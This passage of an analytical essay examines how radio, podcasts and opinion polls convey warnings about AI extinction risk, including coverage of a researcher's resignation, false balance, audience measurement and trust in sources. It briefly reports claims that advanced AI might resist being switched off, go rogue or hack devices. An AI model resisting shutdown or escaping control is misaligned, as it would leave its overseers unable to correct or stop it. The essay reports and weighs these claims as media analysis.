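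But Shapira then asked Vardi what his research had been about, and his answer was more useful than the introduction. The title calls Vardi a "Top AI Professor". He explained that his work on machine reasoning belongs to a tradition now called "Good Old-Fashioned AI", and that most people today use "AI" to mean language models. He also mentioned chairing a study in the early 2000s on whether software jobs would all move to India. The study concluded that the American software industry would survive, and it did, so listeners learned of one social forecast he had helped to get right, which they could not have learned from a citation count.

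Seven minutes in, Shapira asked for his p(doom), and when Vardi objected to the question, Shapira let him spend about five minutes on it. The episode's opening extract is also fair to Vardi, including both his view that extinction is "very unlikely" and his admission that he can't rule it out. But it ends with Shapira asking who would win a fight between humanity and millions of geniuses in a data centre, and cuts off before any answer.

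A sceptic has to work harder here than on most programmes, because Shapira knows the arguments for danger and believes them. He also frames the debate, calling its main part the "Doom Train" and inviting the audience to decide where they would get off. This suggests that extinction is the default outcome and that anyone who doubts it must explain why. Vardi could just as well have asked Shapira to explain why he expects it.

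### Public radio asks a professor

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, broadcasters had to explain an alarming claim within days and in a few minutes. NPR, the American public radio network, carried a news report on 9 September 2026 and an interview with Coxon the next day. In *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), Coxon managed to describe the Hugging Face break-in, imagine an AI that could hack any device on the planet, and answer the objection that people could switch it off. But his reasoning suffered when he said that not wanting to be turned off was "quite a natural desire to arise" in advanced AI. The usual argument about shutdown doesn't depend on desire, and his version sounds as if it projects human drives onto software, which LeCun and Melanie Mitchell complain about.

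Three academics then commented on Coxon's claim for public radio, and their listeners got three different verdicts.

Thomas Dekeyser of the University of Southampton spoke to NPR on 13 September. The host mentioned his university and his book on the history of people refusing technology, but not that he is a cultural geographer. NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026) never answers the question in its headline. Dekeyser repeated the charge that stories about extinction help companies attract investment, and said he would rather discuss data centres' effects on water supplies and electricity bills. His field equips him well to say who benefits from a story, but not whether engineers can control the systems. The host also told listeners that Anthropic gives NPR money, a kind of disclosure podcast hosts seldom make.

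Stuart Geiger, who works on AI and data ethics at the University of California, San Diego, told his local station, KPBS, in *Could AI really lead to the end of humanity?* that anyone who puts a number on extinction is perhaps telling "a science fiction story" that distracts from present harms. He worries less about an AI seizing control of nuclear power plants than about an operator who points his phone at the control panel and asks a chatbot what's going on, which is a good example of a danger that doesn't require superintelligence. But he said that people who imagine extinction sometimes assume AI will gain "some sort of consciousness". Russell has been saying since 2014 that his argument doesn't depend on consciousness, but nobody in the studio mentioned this.

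Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, was the most alarmed of the three. WEMU's *W.K. Kellogg Professor at University of Michigan says AI threat to humanity* reports in its headline that he considers the threat legitimate. He said an "AI doomsday" was definitely possible. He rated disasters by the number of zeros in the number of people affected, and guessed that AI could already cause a level four or five disaster, harming tens or hundreds of thousands of people. He said level nine, which means billions, might be years or even months away.

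Toyama still doubted that AI would kill everyone. He thinks people are very resilient, and that smaller disasters would come first and provoke a revolt against the machines. Fridman takes the same view of accidents, but Yampolskiy rejects it. At one point in the transcript, however, Toyama calls extinction "a pretty strong possibility". He probably meant a strong claim, since he uses that phrase later and repeatedly says he is sceptical. A clip of only those few words would make him appear to support the view he was questioning.

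Broadcasters look for guests differently from podcasters. KPBS advertised Geiger as a "San Diego expert", and WEMU, which broadcasts from near Ann Arbor, found its guest at the university there. Both guests were qualified to talk about AI and society, but neither specialized in controlling advanced AI. Listeners therefore heard different arguments mainly because of where they lived. The guest in San Diego called extinction forecasts a distraction, while the one in Michigan said a disaster affecting billions might be months away.

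Geiger, Toyama and Dekeyser disagree less about what to do. Geiger said AI "absolutely" needs more regulation, and wants every system to have an emergency stop, as factory machines have had since the 1800s. Toyama wants developers to be personally liable, probably under criminal law, for the harm their systems cause. Dekeyser complained that the companies prefer to regulate themselves. If one programme had invited all three, its listeners might have noticed that people can disagree about extinction and still want tighter rules.

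Radio producers can make more room for arguments when they plan ahead. *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (Kaste, 2025) paired a short news report with a longer episode on the arguments for and against, and a reading list that included a rebuttal of Yudkowsky and Soares. However, listeners have to look for the extra material.

### False balance

Journalists often try to be fair by giving each side of a dispute similar space. This misleads the audience when nearly all the experts are on one side. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation could explain it. Readers would have thought that the experts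 were evenly split, although by the later years of that period most climate scientists accepted the human contribution.

The Boykoffs could call this balance false because they could compare the articles with the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which set out what climate scientists agreed on. AI researchers have no equivalent agreement on extinction from AI. The AI Impacts surveys found them widely divided, so a programme that invited both a worried scientist and an unworried one would be reporting a real division.

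A debate that gives each side equal time could still mislead the audience. If a producer puts Yampolskiy opposite LeCun, who gives a figure below 0.01 percent, the audience hears two people who are almost certain. About half of the researchers in the latest survey gave answers between 1 and 25 percent, and neither guest would represent them. The audience would learn that experts disagree but not that many of them are unsure.

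Whether giving guests equal time creates a false balance also depends on the question. If a presenter asks whether the risk is worth taking seriously, equal time would exaggerate support for a guest who says it is zero, since most of the researchers don't consider it negligible. If she asks whether extinction is nearly certain, equal time would exaggerate support for Yampolskiy. Researchers agree much more about some narrower questions, such as whether companies should improve how they contain AI models during tests.

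Long podcasts mostly have the opposite fault, because each episode has only one guest. Some make up for it over time. Fridman interviewed LeCun three months before Yampolskiy, and Rogan interviewed Jensen Huang five months after Yampolskiy. But someone who comes across only one episode or clip doesn't hear the others. A host can correct this in one sentence, as Fridman did when he told listeners what most of the engineers he meets believe.

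### How many people hear it

Edison Research found in its 2025 *Infinite Dial* survey that 55 percent of Americans aged 12 and over had listened to or watched a podcast in the previous month. The Pew Research Center reported the same year that about a third of American adults get news from podcasts at least sometimes. YouTube says that over a billion people a month use it for podcasts. *The Joe Rogan Experience* and *The Diary of a CEO* ranked first and second on Spotify's list of the most popular podcasts worldwide in 2025.

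In January 2025, around the presidential inauguration, the Reuters Institute at Oxford asked people about particular presenters, and 22 percent of its American sample said they had come across news or commentary from Rogan in the previous week. The survey shows how widely he can reach people, but not how many heard his interview with Yampolskiy that July.

People usually quote the number of views for a single episode, but views are counted differently in different places. Since March 2025, YouTube has counted a view of a Short, one of its brief vertical videos, as soon as it starts to play. Under the advertising industry's standard for audio podcasts, a download counts once a device has received a minute of the programme, even if nobody plays it. On X, a post gets a view when it appears on somebody's screen, so many of the 100 million views of Coxon's resignation may have come from people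 scrolling past. Totals also count the same person more than once, especially when they combine an episode with its clips and reissues.

A view count doesn't show how much of the argument people heard, either. Suppose a million people start Hagens's interview with Yampolskiy, and half of the remaining listeners leave every 15 minutes. All of them hear Yampolskiy say in the opening that people must never build a general superintelligence, but only about 90,000 are still listening at 52 minutes, when he tells them to go ahead and develop their tools.

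## What audiences believe and whom they trust

People who listen to a whole interview may reject its argument, or accept it and still worry more about their jobs. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press in October 2026 that his main concern about AI was losing work to self-driving trucks. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that he also mentioned the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". He said he didn't know where AI would end up, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

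Theusch had heard of the danger, wasn't sure whether to believe in it, ranked it below his job and saw nothing he could do about it. Headlines about public opinion often fail to distinguish between awareness, belief, priority and a sense of being able to act, although a warning can increase one without increasing the others.

### Hearing and believing

By mid-September 2026 most Americans had heard at least part of the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In a four-day online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69 percent said they had followed that news, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Some of them may have missed the warnings of extinction behind the companies' calls, and people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news.

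Four pollsters asked about belief or worry within a few weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico (TheBlaze, *Poll*, 2026), and YouGov surveyed 2,051 for CBS News (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). The other two polls are Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

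| Poll | Date in 2026 | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | The risk that AI destroys humanity | 17 percent almost certain, 20 percent significant, 26 percent moderate |
| CBS News | 16–18 September | Whether AI models "will act on their own to harm people" | Most worry that they will |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Whether future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38 percent very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned |
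| ABC News | October | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33 percent high |

A newspaper could cite one respectable poll to report that 73 percent of Americans fear for human survival, or another to report that 33 percent do. Much of the difference comes from the questions. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent might well be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, but "high risk" is a much stronger claim. Politico's top two answers add up to 37 percent, close to ABC's 33. So about a third of Americans seem to think the danger is large, and many more think it's real but smaller.

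Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) adds up the top three answers in Politico's poll to get 63 percent. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reports that another 15 percent saw a very small risk and 7 percent saw none. People who see a very small risk also think AI "could" end humanity, so on a literal reading the headline should have said 78 percent. Thinking that AI could end humanity also doesn't necessarily mean fearing it.

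The 17 percent of respondents who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity hold a view close to Roman Yampolskiy's, which few AI researchers share. Some respondents may not mean it as seriously as he does, since people answer online polls in seconds.

### Ranking the risk and acting on it

ABC's respondents put extinction last among five possible harms. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54 percent that economic inequality would grow. These answers don't show that respondents care less about extinction, because someone can think an event unlikely and still want the government to deal with it first. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose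 AI agents acting on their own. Both polls compare AI's dangers only with one another, so they don't show whether anyone is more concerned about extinction than about rent or medical bills.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults from 7 to 16 October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. About 49 percent called AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24 percent called it that risky for themselves. People who saw a great risk to society but little to themselves were probably thinking of harms such as other people losing their jobs, rather than extinction, which would kill them too.

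People can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving anything up, so their answer is only weak evidence that they will act. Answers also depend on the options offered. Politico found that 48 percent favored pausing AI development and 31 percent favored continuing it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 percent chose to slow development down, and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

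People don't have to believe in extinction to want a pause either. In Politico's poll, 48 percent of respondents wanted one and 37 percent saw a significant or near-certain risk, so at least 11 percent wanted a pause without thinking the risk was that large. The Russian report on this poll gives 47.7 percent as the share of Americans who see such risks, but that is almost certainly the share who wanted a pause.

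There is less evidence of people acting. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows what the caption calls "a small group" of demonstrators outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety in October. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't led to sustained public campaigning. They think people avoid the subject of death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger with their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

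Their explanation is plausible, but a message test measures what people say after reading a message, which leaves out most of what campaigning involves. They also published it ten months before Coxon's resignation, when extinction was much less prominent in the news.

### Where the public and AI experts differ

The public is more pessimistic about AI than the people who work on it. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts that year for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025. Fifty-one percent of the public felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts, eWeek reports. Eleven percent of the public felt more excited than concerned, compared with 47 percent of the experts. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew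 survey shows* (2025) reports that 56 percent of the experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years.

This result may surprise people who know AI experts only as alarmed podcast guests, but it doesn't contradict what researchers told AI Impacts about extinction. The questions behind this result were about overall outlook, and a researcher can expect AI to do a great deal of good and still see a 10 percent chance that it ends terribly.

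Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes wide gaps between experts and the public on employment, the economy and healthcare, with experts more optimistic. Their optimism gives the public little reason to feel better. Experts on neural networks have no special knowledge of what will happen to truck drivers, and many of them will do well out of AI whatever happens to other people's jobs.

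Pew found that similar shares of the public and AI experts want more control and regulation of AI, which the Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* lists among Pew's main findings.

### Whom people trust to speak about AI

For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, between 29 September and 5 October 2025. AI researchers at universities ranked first, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents trusted nobody.

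The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, published the poll. Before answering many of the questions, respondents read that "critics warn of extreme risks" and that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow human-level AI within months. Reading this may have made them more likely to trust researchers. But CARMA, a company that sells media analysis, also found that academics were the most trusted source on AI. Company heads were among the least trusted, although they made up almost half of the commentators in the coverage it studied.

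Quinnipiac's respondents had less trust in the leaders of AI companies. Only 3 percent had a lot, 21 percent had some, and 45 percent had none. In the Bryson Gillette poll, the people who knew the least about AI's capabilities trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers.

Direct evidence about trust in journalists and governments as sources is scarcer. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives net scores, the share of people who trust an institution minus the share who don't. AI companies scored −14, news organisations scored −22, and the federal government also scored lower than the companies. But the question was whether people trusted each institution to use AI responsibly, and somebody who thinks a newspaper uses AI carelessly may still believe what it reports. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used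 appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 2,064 adults, polled from 13 to 15 May, didn't expect government policy to ensure appropriate use. This finding concerns what people expect officials to do, and is weak evidence of whether they would believe an official who warned them.

Source credibility depends on how competent and how trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is, and a single question about trust can't separate the two. Many people probably think, for example, that Sam Altman understands AI very well but would mislead them about it. The polls also ask about categories of people, such as "AI researchers at universities". That category includes both Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, so trusting it doesn't help a listener choose between them.

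Political loyalty may be starting to affect who believes the warnings. In a 2025 survey by Eom and colleagues, about 85 percent of Democrats and 84 percent of Republicans called AI at least somewhat risky for society, though the parties differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. In Politico's September 2026 poll, 43 percent of voters on the left and 34 percent on the right saw at least a significant risk of extinction. In ABC's October poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk. Donald Trump had called the warnings a "hoax", which may have influenced his supporters. But the three pollsters asked different questions, so the gap may not have grown.

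None of these polls measures how much credibility a professor's name adds to a warning. An experimenter could find out by giving everyone the same two-minute warning, randomly attributed to a professor of computer science, the head of an AI company, a former employee of one, a senator or a journalist. Participants would say how likely they thought the disaster was, rank it against other problems, and choose whether to send a real message to their representative. The experimenter would need about 1,570 people for each speaker, or nearly 8,000 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two speakers. Another version should use a reassuring message, because being a professor might add as much credibility to LeCun's reassurances as to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings.

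### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee said exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Stuart Geiger made a similar complaint on KPBS in September 2026, saying he was far more concerned about "authoritarians and oligarchs" using AI for old-fashioned exploitation.

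The complaint assumes that attention is limited and that people who think about extinction would otherwise think about deepfakes or biased software. That may be wrong, because a frightening story about AI can draw readers away from unrelated topics, such as football, and leave them more interested in AI generally. Some critics also say that talk of extinction encourages investment in AI, which makes present harms worse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction.

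In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 American and the rest British. Some participants saw no headlines. The others saw five, with short introductions, about AI as an existential risk, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

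The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict.

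Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Even if headlines had no effect, about three or four would be expected to pass the standard 5% significance test by chance, so they corrected for this. After the correction, the drop in the second experiment narrowly missed the usual threshold. It didn't reappear in the third and largest experiment, where the rating rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11.

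Emma Hoes announced the result online by saying that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to the phrase but points out that any bias she had would have worked against the people who give the warnings, which makes the result more believable.

The ratings call for some caution, because participants rated the impact of extinction-type outcomes about the same as that of immediate harms such as misinformation. Few people can think misinformation would matter as much as human extinction, so perhaps both ratings were near the top of the scale, or participants were reporting how much AI bothered them in general.

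The experiments also let participants worry more about every risk at once, whereas legislators, foundations and editors must divide limited time, money and space. A foundation that pays for research on extinction, for example, can't spend the same money on biased software. The critics are mostly worried about these groups, and showing five headlines to members of the public can't reveal how the groups divide their resources. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point and cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI overlook documented harms. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

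To test the claim about institutions, researchers would have to count the hearings, grants and articles devoted to each subject over several years. They would also need to estimate what those institutions would have done without the warnings, which is much harder than randomly assigning headlines.

### What long videos do

These experiments are a poor guide to the effect of a two-hour interview, because headlines take a minute to read. Severin Field's warning texts took his respondents under five minutes to read and hardly changed their views. A long interview gives listeners time to follow the reasoning and get to like the speaker, but also to get bored or notice a weak answer.

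Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to measure what donors get for their money from channels about AI safety. They multiplied the time people spend watching by three judgements of quality:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the importance of the audience, with an average person set at 1. Qf is how well the video conveys its message, with Robert Miles's explanatory videos set at 1. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the person doing the calculation agrees with the message. Dividing the total by the channel's costs gives a score per dollar. Good channels scored about 150 to 300. Channels that earned their own income did best, as did well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Both scored higher than long podcasts and very short videos.

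The viewing data had some large errors. For channels that hadn't supplied figures, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that viewers watched 33 percent of a video, so a two-hour interview with a million views would get 39.6 million viewer-minutes. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI, replied that people watched only about 12 percent of his most popular podcasts. At that rate, the same interview would get 14.4 million. He also said that the 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast belonged to its whole channel, and that the podcast had about 1 million. His corrections raised his own score from 18 to 389, and he had a stake in the ranking because donors might use it. Abramovitch accepted some of the criticism but stood by his estimate of Trazzi's costs.

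The weights can affect a video's score more than the data do. Abramovitch and Chen suggest that Qa should normally lie between 0.1 and 100 and Qf between 0.01 and 10, so two people could give the same video scores that differ by a factor of a million. Abramovitch and Chen gave Miles's audience a high rating partly because everyone they asked about AI safety creators thought of him first, and three people said they worked in the field because of his videos. These answers are evidence of his influence, but they didn't ask the viewers who lost interest.

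They also compared their scores with the cost of paying people an average global wage of 6 dollars an hour to watch, which would buy 10 viewer-minutes per dollar. That figure has no quality weights, so the comparison makes the channels look better than they should. More basically, the formula doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. A video that convinced nobody would score the same as one that convinced everyone, if people watched both for equally long and the judges gave them equal marks. The estimate may still help a donor avoid an expensive channel that few people watch.

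### When concern rises after an interview

The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Joe Rogan and *The Diary of a CEO* released their interviews with scientists who warn about AI during those months, but the timing alone does not show that the interviews caused the rise.

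But many other things happened to the same people in that period. More of them used AI at work, read about layoffs or heard of plans for a data centre nearby. Worry was also growing before most of these interviews. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63 percent of 1,001 registered voters polled in December 2025 were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes worsened in 2026 after two years of improvement, so pollsters disagree on when the decline began.

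Even more happened in September 2026. Hagens released his interview with Yampolskiy on the first of the month, but then Coxon resigned, the head of Anthropic called for a slower pace and Hinton briefed senators. Brumfiel's radio report was introduced with the claim that fears of AI wiping out humanity "are surging". In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent. If the August sample was about the same size, a change of up to 4 points could easily be chance. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life had slipped from 55 percent in March to 53. Neither question is about extinction, so fear of it could have risen without changing either figure.

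The size of its audience also limits how much one interview can directly shift national opinion. If 5 percent of American adults heard it, or about 13 million people, 60 percent of them would have to go from unworried to worried to raise the national figure by 3 points. An interview can reach more people through clips and news reports, but then the editors who chose the extracts are partly responsible for any effect.

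Influence can also run the other way, since hosts invite people to discuss what their listeners already worry about. Comparing listeners with everyone else doesn't show whether an interview changed their views, because people who choose to listen to two hours on human extinction probably held different views already. A researcher could avoid this problem by paying a random half of a large group to watch Lex Fridman's interview with Yampolskiy and the other half to watch one on an unrelated subject. She should question both halves again a month later, when many viewers will have forgotten the percentage but some may still remember the argument.
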